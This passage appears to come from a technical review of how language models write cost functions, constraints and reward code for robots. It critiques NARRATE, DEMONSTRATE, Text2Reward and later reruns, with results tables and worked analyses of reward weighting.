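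The planner must satisfy every hard constraint, but GPT-4 may have written the wrong constraint. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not verify the constraints, so it cannot guarantee safe execution.

### Moving to the next subtask

NARRATE goes on to the next subtask as soon as one of three conditions holds:

$$J(t) \le \epsilon_1, \qquad \Delta J(t) \le \epsilon_2, \qquad t - t_0 \ge t_{\max}$$

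$J$ is the current value of the objective, $\Delta J$ is its change since the previous step, and $t_0$ is when the subtask began. Engineers tune the three limits.

The first condition is a problem because it applies one threshold to costs that GPT-4 writes afresh each time. A threshold of 0.0001 means within 1 cm if the cost is a squared distance in metres, but within 0.1 mm if it is a plain distance. An objective to move away from something, written as minus the distance, is negative from the start and would end the subtask immediately. In the frying pan example, the condition would probably never hold. If the handles are 40 cm apart, the cost at any moment cannot fall below $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$. Even when the cost is low, it shows only that the gripper is in position, and the cube may have slipped out on the way.

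The second condition, a cost that has stopped changing, handles the frying pan. But the cost also stops changing when the gripper is stuck behind an obstacle. A gripper that follows a circular path around a plate at a constant small lag has a constant cost too, so the wiping could end just as it got going. (The formula also needs an absolute value. Without one, either a falling or a rising cost would satisfy it at once, depending on which way the difference is taken.)

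A time limit prevents the robot from waiting forever, but a slow arm can run out of time halfway. If the next subtask is to open the gripper, the cube falls. The rule has no separate outcome for failure, so the robot continues with the plan whether it finished the subtask or ran out of time.

### What the constraints added

Ismail and colleagues ran six simulated tasks 50 times each, with the positions of all objects known. In four tasks, one arm had to stack cubes, arrange them in an L, build a pyramid from them, or wipe a pan with a sponge. In the other two, two arms had to carry a wet sponge to a sink without dripping, or put a frying pan on the stove and a steak in the pan. One baseline was Code as Policies with ready-made skills for picking, placing and moving. The other was VoxPoser, in which a language model's code builds a 3D map of where the gripper should and shouldn't go. The table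 gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Method | Stack | L | Pyramid | Wipe | Wet sponge | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 98 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| VoxPoser | 26 | 0 | 16 | 48 | 6 | 0 |
| NARRATE, no constraints | 50 | 24 | 32 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| NARRATE | 92 | 58 | 76 | 62 | 68 | 30 |

NARRATE succeeded in 64% of runs on average, compared with 39% without constraints and 25% for Code as Policies. Code as Policies did best only at stacking, which needs nothing beyond its pick-and-place skill. Nobody picked the best of several drafts, so these figures are closer to what a user would get than the 90% reported for Language to Rewards.

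Nearly all of the benefit of constraints came from the cube tasks and the steak task. On the three cube tasks, constraints cut the share of runs that failed through a collision from 48%, 66% and 58% to 2%, 12% and 2%, respectively. The differences on the wiping and sponge tasks are too small to be meaningful with 50 runs. Constraints also shortened successful single-arm runs from an average of 38 seconds to 23, because the version without constraints had to be prompted to move the gripper above each object first.

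This ablation shows that telling the planner about obstacles helps a great deal, but not that a hard constraint works better than a heavily weighted penalty. In the weaker version, GPT-4 wrote only an objective, and Ismail and colleagues do not describe asking it to include a penalty for nearness to obstacles. Comparing a constraint with a penalty would have required a third version.

Ismail and colleagues trace most of NARRATE's failures to incoherent plans from the Task Planner, which suggests that writing the mathematics was not the main difficulty. None of the 300 runs failed because code would not execute. The failures were either collisions or runs that ended without fulfilling the instruction. The system did best when a human expert took over the planning and dictated the subtasks one by one.

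According to the *NARRATE* project page, NARRATE also worked on a physical Franka arm with the same prompts as in simulation. In ten runs per task, it succeeded 7 times at the stack, 7 at the L, 9 at the pyramid and 9 at wiping. All three stacking failures were collisions. A constraint keeps the gripper away from the cube's estimated position, but the cameras located objects only to within about a centimetre.

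### Learning the costs instead

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two of whose authors also worked on NARRATE, argues against having a language model write the objective, for three reasons. First, the Optimization Designer's prompt contains worked examples that pair a sentence with a cost and constraints, and writing those takes a control engineer, which defeats much of the purpose of instructing a robot in ordinary language. Second, small changes to a prompt can change the success rate a lot, though the paper supports this with general research on prompting and does not test it on NARRATE's prompts. Third, there is no principled way to catch a wrong objective before the robot moves.

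The alternative from Rickenbach and colleagues keeps the Task Planner, but the language model no longer writes the mathematics. The cost has a fixed form, $\theta^\top \phi(x, u)$, where $\phi$ is a set of features chosen in advance and $\theta$ contains their weights. A language model converts a subtask such as "0.05 meters right of object one" into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network converts the embedding into weights. They trained the network on 20 demonstrations of each of 90 subtasks by finding the weights under which the demonstrated movements look close to optimal. They learned the constraints from further demonstrations in which the movements avoid an unsafe region.

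Before the robot moves, the system compares each subtask's embedding with those of the demonstrated subtasks. If the embedding is too far from theirs, the Task Planner tries again, and after five failed attempts the system rejects the task. This helps catch unfamiliar requests, but a familiar subtask can still be the wrong one.

In 50 simulated runs per task, DEMONSTRATE succeeded in 88% of stacks, 60% of Ls and 80% of pyramids. NARRATE succeeded in 92%, 58% and 76%, so the two performed about equally well.

 

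On the wiping task, DEMONSTRATE succeeded in 94% of runs and NARRATE in 62%, but the two systems received different instructions. NARRATE was told to clean the pan with the sponge, while DEMONSTRATE was also told to use circular movements. Most of NARRATE's failures were planning failures, which occurred in 34% of its runs and 2% of DEMONSTRATE's. Learned costs cannot explain that difference, because they are used only after planning.

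Learning from demonstrations narrows the range of requests the robot can handle. The demonstrations covered movements of 4 to 12 cm. The robot opened a drawer by 5.8 cm when asked for 5 cm, and by 8.9 cm when asked for 10 cm. It rejected a request for 15 cm, which a model writing its own formula could meet by changing one number. The experiment also still relied on an engineer, since the demonstrations came from a controller that could already do the subtasks. Rickenbach and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for human demonstrations.

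### Constraints for spacecraft and cars

Newer models may need fewer worked examples. *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (Brosius, Takubo et al., 2026) used GPT-5.2 to add hard constraints to a program that plans how one spacecraft moves around another. One requirement was to stay within 30 m of the target for at least 15,000 seconds in the middle of the trajectory. The model received the existing code, a mathematical description of the problem and the new requirement. In 100 trials for each of three requirements, it succeeded 98, 98 and 95 times in a single call. Without the mathematical description, it succeeded 5, 0 and 0 times. An expert still had to write that description, but only once for all three requirements.

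The third requirement shows how easily a constraint can differ from the sentence it is meant to encode. The requirement limits the total change in speed during the first half of the flight to 2 mm/s, but Brosius and colleagues' reference code limits each time step separately, which would allow far more in total. It also requires the spacecraft to stay behind its target for the first 75% of the flight, but the printed code repeatedly checks only the midpoint. The paper does not explain the test behind the 95% figure, so that figure should be treated with some caution.

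All three requirements are convex, which roughly means that the permitted region has no holes or dents, so a solver can reliably find the best plan. "Stay within 30 m" is convex, but "stay at least 2 cm from the red cube" is not, because it cuts a hole in the permitted space and a solver can get stuck on the wrong side of it. The agent in *PLUTO* (2026) also writes constraints for spacecraft and handles the non-convex ones by solving a series of convex approximations.

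In work on driving, the model has been given less freedom to write mathematics. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let it set only weights and a reference speed. In *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model picks a driving task, and six hand-written MPC components carry it out. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) have it write scripts that switch between ready-made planners. For robot arms, *CoRAL* (2026) prompts the model for a complete cost function, but the prompt lists "contact or interaction constraints" among the weighted terms, so they count as costs here.

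### Two methods that leave the objective alone

Wu, Ai and Li (2025), in *InstructMPC*, use language to improve the controller's forecasts. In one of their examples, a building's battery controller is told that a conference deadline is approaching and many people are running experiments. The language model assigns probabilities to a set of scenarios, and the system averages the disturbances recorded in each, such as extra demand for electricity. MPC then plans with that forecast and an unchanged cost function. After each stretch of operation, the system fine-tunes the model on what happened. For linear systems, Wu and colleagues prove that the extra cost compared with the best fixed model in hindsight grows only as $O(\sqrt{T \log T})$ over $T$ steps, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the forecasts depend linearly on the model's parameters, which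 is not true of the LLaMA model in their experiments.

*Language Movement Primitives* (Dai, Christie and colleagues, 2026) uses no objective. The robot follows an equation in which a spring pulls the gripper to a goal while an extra force bends the path. The language model sets the goal's height and orientation and the weights that shape the force. On 31 real tabletop tasks with five trials each, the robot succeeded in 54% of trials at the first attempt and 65% with up to three rounds of human feedback per subtask. The best baseline reached 35%.

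The equation guarantees that the motion converges to its goal, but it doesn't account for obstacles along the way. Four of the tasks had versions with and without obstacles. When no feedback was given, their average success rate was 70% without obstacles and 35% with them.

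## Objectives as dense reward code for reinforcement learning

Each NARRATE objective guides a planner through one short movement, whereas a reward for reinforcement learning has to guide a policy through the whole task. In Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 writes such a reward as a Python function, which can use any terms, conditions and library calls. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on it.

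### From the instruction to a trained policy

One of the two benchmarks in the study is ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The prompt for it casts GPT-4 as an expert in robotics, reinforcement learning and code generation, and then gives, in this order:

1. the robot and its action space (seven numbers between −1 and 1, which shift, turn and open or close the gripper)
2. the usual ingredients of a manipulation reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, a penalty on large actions, and optional constraints on the object or robot
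3. a listing of the objects and variables that the code may use
4. some tips, one of which is that a staged reward in nested if-else statements can make training more stable
5. the instruction, such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters"
6. a request to explain the task step by step and then write `compute_dense_reward(self, action)`, which returns a single number.

The few-shot version adds one example to the prompt, an instruction from another task and its reward code. Xie and colleagues used only one because more would not fit in GPT-4's context window. If the generated code crashes, the model repairs it before training starts. Xie and colleagues sampled the model's answers at temperature 0.7, so repeating the same prompt would produce somewhat different code.

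They trained on each task with one of two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of fresh episodes, shifts the policy slightly towards the actions that did better than expected, and discards the batch. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old experience, learns from it repeatedly, and adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward.

The ManiSkill2 experiments used low discount factors, 0.85 for PPO and 0.95 for SAC. At 0.85, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 4% as much as an immediate one. A bonus for finishing the task therefore has little influence on what the policy does early in an episode, so most of the learning signal there has to come from the graded terms.

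### Two functions for lifting a cube

Xie and colleagues include sample functions for several tasks, and the two for Lift Cube show how much a single example changes the code. In the table below, $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the cube and $z$ is the height of the cube's centre, both in metres. The cube is 4 cm wide, so $z$ is 0.02 when it rests on the tabletop.

| Part of the reward | Zero-shot function | Few-shot function |
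|---|---|---|
| Reaching | $-0.4\,d$ | $1 - \tanh(5d)$ |
| Grasping | 0.2 if grasped | 1 if grasped |
| Lifting | $-0.4\,\lvert z - 0.2\rvert$ at all times | $1 - \tanh(5\,\lvert 0.2 - (z - 0.02)\rvert)$, only if grasped |
| Success | $0.1\,(z - 0.2)$ extra once $z \ge 0.2$ | 5 in place of all other terms, if the cube is up and the arm nearly still |
| Large actions | $-0.01$ times the size of the action | no penalty |

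The comments in the zero-shot function label four stages, but the code always adds the first three together. The prompt included the advice that nested if-else statements help, but GPT-4 left out the conditions needed to separate these stages. The few-shot function includes such conditions, rewarding lifting only after a grasp and returning early on success. Xie and colleagues observe that GPT-4 picked up this format much more readily from an example than from an instruction.

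The next table gives the reward per step in a few situations, leaving out the small action penalty. The last column is the oracle reward for the same task.

| Situation | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | −0.152 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gripper at the cube | −0.072 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cube grasped on the table | 0.128 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| Cube lifted 0.2 m, arm moving | 0.194 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
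| Cube lifted 0.2 m, arm still | 0.194 | 5.00 | 2.25 |

In the zero-shot function, closing the gripper adds 0.2 to the reward and the entire lift adds 0.066. Lifting was presumably supposed to add more, since GPT-4 gave it a weight of 0.4 and grasping a weight of 0.2. But grasping is either 0 or 1, whereas the height error is in metres and is at most 0.18, so the larger weight multiplies a much smaller number.

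The same pattern appears in the other zero-shot functions. For Lift Cube, Pick Cube, Turn Faucet and the two cabinet tasks, the main weights add up to 1, as if each weight were a share of importance and each term ranged from 0 to 1. In Pick Cube, where the robot must bring a cube to a point in the air, grasping the cube adds 0.4 to the reward and carrying it 20 cm to its goal adds 0.1. The few-shot function avoids this problem by using the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any distance into the range from 0 to 1.

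### What the imbalance does to learning

Multiplying a whole reward function by ten does not change which policy is best, so proportions matter more than totals. A policy that starts 20 cm from the cube, grasps it and then holds it on the table has already gained 81% of the possible improvement in reward under the zero-shot function, compared with 42% under the few-shot function.

This matters because a policy that lifts poorly risks dropping the cube. Suppose each attempted lift either succeeds or drops the cube next to the gripper. Under the zero-shot function, holding the cube on the table earns more reward on average than trying to lift it if more than 25% of lifts end in a drop. The threshold is 69% under the few-shot function, provided the arm comes to rest after lifting, and 80% under the oracle reward. The calculation is crude because it leaves out the robot's ability to pick the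 cube up again, but it suggests why a learner might keep holding the cube on the table while most of its lifts still fail.

With SAC, the absolute size of the reward also matters because the algorithm adds an entropy bonus for varied actions. On ManiSkill2, this bonus started with a weight of 0.2, so each extra nat of entropy per step added three times as much as the zero-shot function gave for the entire lift, at least until the algorithm lowered the weight.

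The target height in the zero-shot function is also slightly too low. The reward peaks when the cube's centre is 20 cm above the table, but the centre starts at 2 cm, which GPT-4's code does not account for, so the cube is lifted only 18 cm. The oracle counts the task as done only at 22 cm. Raising the cube the last 2 cm lowers the reward by 0.006 per step, so a policy that maximized this function perfectly would never succeed. In practice, a trained policy may well overshoot by that much.

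The few-shot function gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, the same values as the benchmark's expert-written oracle reward for Pick Cube. Even the variable names match, so the Pick Cube oracle was almost certainly the example in the prompt. The few-shot function for Pick Cube in turn uses the Lift Cube oracle's values, 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp.

The swap undercuts one of the paper's conclusions. On Pick Cube, the few-shot function trained better policies than the oracle, and Xie and colleagues take its different weights as a sign that language models can tune reward weights. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 copied weights that experts had chosen for a related task, and these happened to work better. The copied weights also leave almost no bonus for success, since a robot that holds the cube exactly at the goal while still moving already receives 2.25, before a small action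 penalty. The reward of 5 in the Lift Cube function is therefore probably less important than the balance between the earlier stages.

### Results on seventeen manipulation tasks

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on ten tasks from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill2, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. In Meta-World, a fixed arm does short tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping a puck into a hole. The ManiSkill2 tasks involve lifting, moving and stacking cubes, turning on a faucet, opening a cabinet door or drawer with a mobile robot, and pushing a swivel chair with two arms. Starting positions varied in both benchmarks, and physical properties such as friction also varied in ManiSkill2.

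They trained policies with five random seeds and compared the learning curves with the oracle reward's. On 13 of the 17 tasks, the generated code did about as well as the oracle or better in both final success rate and learning speed. Only the training varied between seeds, not the generated code, so the result is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would write an equally good function if asked again.

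The generated code beat the oracle on four of those tasks:

| Task | Benchmark | Advantage over the oracle | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle Press | Meta-World | faster learning | zero-shot |
| Drawer Open | Meta-World | higher success rate | zero-shot |
| Pick Cube | ManiSkill2 | higher success rate | few-shot |
| Open Cabinet Door | ManiSkill2 | faster learning | few-shot, with zero-shot better still |

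All of the Meta-World results come from zero-shot prompts, so more than half of the evidence involves no example code. Those tasks are mostly easy, however. Pressing a handle or closing a door takes one continuous push, and the sum of the distances from gripper to handle and from handle to goal describes that quite well. On ManiSkill2, Xie and colleagues tried both zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and the figure of 13 combines results from both. A user with no library of working reward code would probably get results closer to the zero-shot curves, which were much worse than the few-shot ones on two of the ManiSkill2 tasks. Neither kind of prompt produced a first draft that reliably solved Stack Cube.

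As a baseline, Xie and colleagues adapted the Language to Rewards prompt for reinforcement learning. It worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks, where it matched the zero-shot code. One reason is that its fixed terms treat an object as a single point. That is good enough for a cube but not for the seat and arms of a chair, which the simulator represents as a cloud of surface points. One line of free-form code can compute the distance from the gripper to the nearest of those points.

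Xie and colleagues also ran the policies for Pick Cube and Stack Cube on a physical Franka arm, using a depth camera and a segmentation model to locate the cubes. They present videos of both tasks. These runs test whether the policies transfer to the physical arm, and they add little evidence about the reward code.

### Where one example helped and where it hurt

Few-shot prompts usually did better than zero-shot prompts. The Lift Cube functions illustrate Xie and colleagues' explanation: GPT-4 learned from the example to use conditions to separate approaching, grasping and lifting. An example can also mislead the model, as on Turn Faucet and Open Cabinet Door, where the zero-shot code did better.

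The few-shot function for the faucet rewards turning the handle only while the gripper grasps it, just as the cube functions reward lifting only after a grasp. A cube has to be grasped before it can be lifted, but a finger can turn a faucet handle by pushing it from one side. Under the few-shot function, a policy that learns to push the handle gets no reward for turning it until the faucet is fully on. The zero-shot function rewards the rotation whether or not the gripper grasps the handle, and so does the oracle, which has no grasping term.

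The units also helped the zero-shot function this time. It weights rotation at 0.7 and grasping at 0.2, and rotation is in radians, so a turn of 1 radian adds 0.7 to the reward. The weighting habit that made the lift count for almost nothing therefore did no harm here.

Xie and colleagues' explanation for Open Cabinet Door is harder to accept. They write that the few-shot function leaves out the change in the door's position, but the function they print includes it. While the door is short of its target position, the code adds twice the (negative) difference between the door's current and target positions.

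The zero-shot function they print for this task is odder still. Apart from its import statements it is identical to the one for Open Cabinet Drawer, and its comments mention only a drawer. It pays 1 at every step in which the handle is still, even if the door is closed. Opening a door by 1 radian adds just 0.4 per step, and the robot forfeits the payment of 1 for as long as the door is moving. It also charges 0.2 times the size of every action. This looks like a reward for doing nothing, yet the zero-shot code reportedly did better than the few-shot code. The printed functions are probably not the ones behind the published curves, at least for this task. (For Lift Cube, the printed code does match the description in the text.)

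The general point about relevance still seems right. The few-shot cabinet functions multiply the action penalty by 0.000001, an unusual constant that also appears in the oracle for pushing a chair. If the chair oracle was the retrieved example, GPT-4 wrote its door-opening code from an example that includes nothing about gripping a handle. The retrieval step compares only the wording of the instructions, and similarly worded instructions for a mobile robot can require different movements.

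### Locomotion without an oracle

Six other behaviours had no expert reward for comparison, so Xie and colleagues watched 100 rollouts of each and agreed on which ones succeeded. All six used zero-shot prompts. Hopper, a one-legged robot confined to a plane, moved forward in 100% of rollouts, did a front flip in 99% and a back flip in 100%. Ant, which has four legs, moved forward in 94%, lay down in 98% and waved a leg in 95%. The instruction to "lie down" was ambiguous, however.

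These are impressive numbers for behaviours that nobody had written a reward for, but the judges were the system's developers and knew what each robot was supposed to be doing. The code for the back flip raises another doubt. Its main term is the absolute value of the foot joint's rotation speed:

$$r_{\text{flip}} = \lvert \omega_{\text{foot}} \rvert$$

The function therefore rewards forward and backward rotation equally. The other terms penalize a low torso and slow movement and reward travelling forwards. No term in the function favors a backward flip, so the policy may have learned the requested direction by chance. If all 100 rollouts came from one trained policy, they measure how consistently that policy moves, and training again with the same function might have produced a front flip.

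### Llama-2, Code Llama and later open models

Xie and colleagues repeated the zero-shot Meta-World experiment with two open-weight models, Code Llama and Llama-2. GPT-4 did better on most tasks and varied less between seeds. Code Llama had moderate success, with large variation on Window Close and Door Unlock. Llama-2 fell behind on Drawer Open and Door Close but came close to GPT-4 on Button Press. They comment that the gap between GPT-4 and the open-weight models was larger than on existing math and coding benchmarks, and propose reward writing as a benchmark for language models.

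They describe Llama-2 and Code Llama as the strongest open models, but they tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the smallest in its family, and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The comparison shows that small open models of 2023 wrote worse rewards than GPT-4, but not how much of the difference came from size.

Larger open models have since matched proprietary models, at least on one task. In *Text2Touch* (2025), language models wrote rewards for a robot hand that rotates an object by touch. In the first stage of training in simulation, policies averaged 5.42 rotations with rewards from Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and 5.26 with rewards from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 5.46 for GPT-4o and 5.41 for OpenAI's o1. All eight models tested scored between 5.26 and 5.49. But the method revises its rewards over several rounds, which could hide differences in the quality of first drafts.

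### Reruns with newer models

Several groups have since retrained Text2Reward's functions or asked newer models for first drafts. Most did so to get a baseline for their own methods, so low scores warrant some caution.

The 2023 result still holds for fairly simple manipulation. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) presents ARCHIE, a system in which GPT-4 writes the reward in one attempt, following a required mathematical structure. Policies trained with these rewards learned to complete all ten test tasks, which included pushing, picking, insertion and two-arm work, with high success rates on most. GPT-4 also wrote programs to control the robot directly, but these solved none of the tasks.

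Results differ on harder tasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* reuses the published Text2Reward functions where they exist, preferring the few-shot ones, and generates new ones for other tasks. On two of the new tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the baselines stayed below 15%, while the paper's own method reached nearly 100%. The baselines include the expert-written reward, so human reward design may also do badly on these tasks.

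*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards that GPT-4o wrote directly from the task and environment descriptions. With these rewards, success rates on Pick Cube and Open Cabinet Door barely rose during training. Success rates were much higher when GPT-4o first laid out the task as a graph of subgoals, and higher still when the prompt contained examples of such graphs. With several rounds of revision, success on Pick Cube reached 86.2%. GPT-4o, a year newer than the original GPT-4, still seemed to need an example or some imposed structure on the same cube task.

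The most recent rerun of Text2Reward itself is more favourable. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) compared several reward-writing methods on seven locomotion tasks, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each method followed its own protocol for the number of candidate rewards, presumably one for Text2Reward. The table compares Text2Reward with Eureka and ROOT, the researchers' own method, which revises rewards using a video model's comments on the trained robot.

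| Task | Text2Reward | Eureka | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 robot dog, trot (%) | 78.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Go2 robot dog, pace (%) | 77.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Go2 robot dog, canter (%) | 67.8 | 0.8 | 70.5 |
| Ant, sideways crab crawl (%) | 65.2 | 1.8 | 47.7 |
| Ant, spider creep (%) | 15.9 | 1.0 | 35.5 |
| Hopper, fast hop (speed × survival) | 0.73 | 0.19 | 1.82 |
| HalfCheetah, fast run (speed × survival) | 7.08 | 1.79 | 6.99 |

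Text2Reward beat Eureka on six of the seven tasks, despite Eureka's extra rounds of training. The setup probably put Eureka at a disadvantage, because its revisions depend on numbers and the tasks were described only in sentences. The spread in these results comes from three evaluation seeds, so gaps of a few points could easily disappear with another training run.

The Hopper result qualifies the 100% from 2023. Any forward motion satisfies "Move in the forward direction", but when the instruction asked for speed, Text2Reward's policy scored less than half as much as ROOT's, and a video model rated its match to the instruction at 1.33 out of 5. A policy can also score well but match the instruction poorly. On the crab crawl, Text2Reward had the best foot-contact score of all the methods, but its match rating was only 2.72, compared with 4.44 for ROOT.

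Reward code written without feedback does worst on dexterous tasks. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the source code of simulated tasks for robot hands and asked for 16 rewards per task, without feedback. Success rates were close to zero on two of the harder tasks, lifting a pot with both hands and handling a kettle. Because the model had 16 attempts at each task, this is stronger evidence against single-pass translation than one failed attempt would be.

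They trace many failures to reward terms that sound relevant but don't help. When the task is to lift the pot, for example, a model may reward upward speed. But that speed changes abruptly whenever the hands and the pot collide, and training on it can collapse.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to run experiments on other tasks beforehand, so that the reward code for a new task can still be written in a single pass. On 14 other hand tasks, they varied the weights of the reward terms, trained policies with each combination, and estimated which terms affect success. They put the resulting causal graph in the prompt, with an instruction to set the irrelevant terms to zero. With the graph, the average success rate on six new tasks was 0.85. A graph built from all 20 hand tasks also transferred to ManiSkill2, with success rates of 0.64 on Pick Cube, 0.89 on Open Cabinet Door and 0.80 on Turn Faucet.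 Yang and colleagues again generated 16 candidates per round and evaluated the set, so a user who generates only one would probably see lower success rates.

GPT-5 has produced stronger results than any of these, but with repeated revision. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), it watched videos of the trained policies and revised its rewards over five rounds, with four candidates per round. The final rewards clearly outperformed expert-written dense rewards on 12 ManiSkill tasks. Each final reward took up to 20 training runs to produce, and the comparison does not show how good the first one was.

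An ablation by Yang and colleagues gives the best evidence of what a first draft lacks. When they had DeepSeek-V3.2 infer the graph of causes and effects from the task description and kept the rest of the procedure the same, average success fell from 0.85 to 0.09. The model could write the code and name plausible terms, but it could not identify which terms would help a policy learn. In this experiment, that information came from training runs on other tasks.

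## The hand-built description of the environment

Naming plausible terms is easier than it looks, because the prompt lists most of what a term can refer to. When GPT-4 wrote `self.robot.check_grasp(self.cubeA)` into a reward for lifting a cube, engineers had already named the cube, programmed the grasp test and described both in the prompt. This hand-written description of the objects, variables and functions that the model may use is called the environment abstraction. It is needed to connect the model's knowledge of cubes to the numbers in the simulator.

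### What people write beforehand

In Text2Reward, the description consists of Python classes that list attributes and functions but contain no working code. Xie and colleagues call it an "expert abstraction" and expect an environment's developers to write it. They chose classes over a flat list because classes use less of the prompt and resemble code that language models have seen in training.

The table compares what people supplied for Text2Reward's ManiSkill2 tasks with what they supplied for Language to Rewards.

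| | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | classes for the robot and each kind of object | a closed list, such as apple, bowl and drawer handle |
| Sizes and units | half the cube's width (0.02, "in meters") | the robot dog's torso height on four feet and on two |
| Ready-made tests | `check_grasp`, `check_static` | none |
| Goal values | `target_qpos`, a joint's target position | a scale on which 1 means fully open |
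| Shapes | point clouds of surfaces | one point per object |
| Guidance on the objective | a five-part recipe and a hint to use nested if-else | a template for each robot body, cost terms and default weights |

Several of these entries provide more than a name. `check_grasp` returns whether the robot is grasping an object, which would otherwise take some physics to determine. Its angle limit, 85 degrees by default, presumably bounds how far the contact forces may tilt from the fingers' closing direction. `target_qpos` holds the joint position at which a faucet or cabinet door counts as open.

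The instructions in these experiments also contain expert knowledge. A user would say "turn on the faucet", but the instruction for Turn Faucet adds that the task ends when "qpos of faucet handle is larger than target qpos", which specifies the two variables to compare and the direction of the comparison. The instruction for stacking cubes requires cube A to be static and out of the gripper at the end, and the environment description has a function for checking each condition.

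In Language to Rewards, GPT-4 is not allowed to add to the list of objects. One entry, `drawer_center`, is only a point in space, but without it GPT-4 could hardly have expressed the instruction "put the apple inside the drawer" in one of the demonstrations. The user in that demonstration told the system to assume that the drawer was on the floor, so the robot did not need to lift the apple. Other lines in the prompts set conventions (a heading of zero is east) or supply facts about the scene (the bowl is big enough for all the other objects). Yu and colleagues list the hand-written templates among the system's limitations and suggest automating them.

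### How much of the reward the model designs

Xie and colleagues describe Text2Reward as automating the generation and shaping of dense rewards. Full automation would require GPT-4 to choose the relevant quantities, balance them, and determine what counts as completing the task.

GPT-4 made very few choices of its own in the zero-shot reward function for Lift Cube. It wrote the three terms the recipe required and added one for grasping, for which the prompt already included a test.

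GPT-4 did more on other tasks, where it designed reward terms itself. In Push Chair, the chair must not fall over, but no variable gives its tilt. GPT-4 computed the tilt from the chair's pose, as the angle between the chair's own vertical axis and true vertical. The expert-written reward uses the same formula, and GPT-4 had no example to copy it from. To make the four-legged Ant wave its right front leg, GPT-4 rewarded movement in that leg's two joints, penalized movement in the other six, and penalized any drifting or turning of the torso.

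In Text2Reward, GPT-4 also chose the relative weights of the reward terms, often badly when it had no example. Language to Rewards used default weights set by engineers. In both systems, the definition of a finished task came mostly from people.

### Rewriting terms without the ready-made parts

Taking the prepared parts away gives a better idea of what they contribute. The few-shot function for Lift Cube adds 1 to the reward if `check_grasp` returns true. Without that function, GPT-4 could have used the gripper's position and openness:

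```python
near = np.linalg.norm(self.robot.ee_pose.p - self.cubeA.pose.p) < 0.01
closed = self.robot.gripper_openness < 0.52
reward += 1.0 if near and closed else 0.0
```

The model would need to use the Franka gripper's maximum opening of 8 cm to work out that a 4 cm cube holds the fingers at an openness of 0.5. The threshold of 0.52 leaves room for small errors, but it also means the policy can collect the grasp reward with the fingers 0.8 mm short of the cube on each side. This flaw would probably do little damage, since the policy can only increase its reward further by raising the cube, which requires contact.

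The larger drawback is that the new term works for only one size of cube. A 5 cm cube needs a threshold of about 0.65. The width of a faucet handle isn't listed, so the model would have to measure it from the point cloud. `check_grasp` handles all of these cases.

Removing `target_qpos` has a different effect. The main term in the zero-shot faucet function is

$$-0.7\,\max(0,\; q_{\text{target}} - q)$$

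where $q$ is the angle of the handle. Without a target, the obvious substitute is $0.7\,q$. Up to the target, both terms rise by 0.7 per radian, so a policy would probably learn to turn the handle about equally well. But the substitute keeps rewarding rotation past the target, and the model has to guess that a larger angle means a more open faucet. If it guesses wrong, it rewards keeping the faucet shut. The original instruction settles the matter with the word "larger".

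A good programmer can rebuild `check_grasp` from other variables, but can't deduce how far a faucet must turn to count as on, because the task's designers chose that threshold. GPT-4 therefore assembles the reward and sometimes invents parts of it, while people define the task and provide the variables and functions that GPT-4 builds on.

The description may also include some expert tuning. The zero-shot function for Lift Cube calls `check_grasp` with an angle limit of 30 degrees. The expert's code uses the same value, but the description that Xie and colleagues print has 85. Generated functions also use names missing from the printed description, such as `goal_height`, so the description evidently varied by task, and the version for Lift Cube may have included the 30.

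Good components do not guarantee a good objective, however. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted Language to Rewards to a new set of tasks and built its functions, where possible, from the components of expert-written rewards. The objectives GPT-4 produced this way did comparably well on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but fell far behind on tasks with many joints.

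### Errors in using the description

Xie and colleagues checked 200 generated functions by hand to see how often GPT-4 uses the description correctly. The functions covered ten ManiSkill2 tasks, with ten functions per task from each kind of prompt. GPT-4 received no error messages and had no chance to repair its code.

| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an attribute of the wrong class | 6% | 4% |
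| Invents an attribute | 3% | 2% |
| Syntax or matrix-shape error | 3% | 3% |
| Imports the wrong package function | 1% | 1% |
| Runs without error | 87% | 90% |

Nine of the 13 zero-shot errors involve attributes, such as reading a joint position from a cube, which has no joints. GPT-4 made these mistakes even though it was given a description of the environment about a page long. They matter little in practice because the model normally repairs code that crashes.

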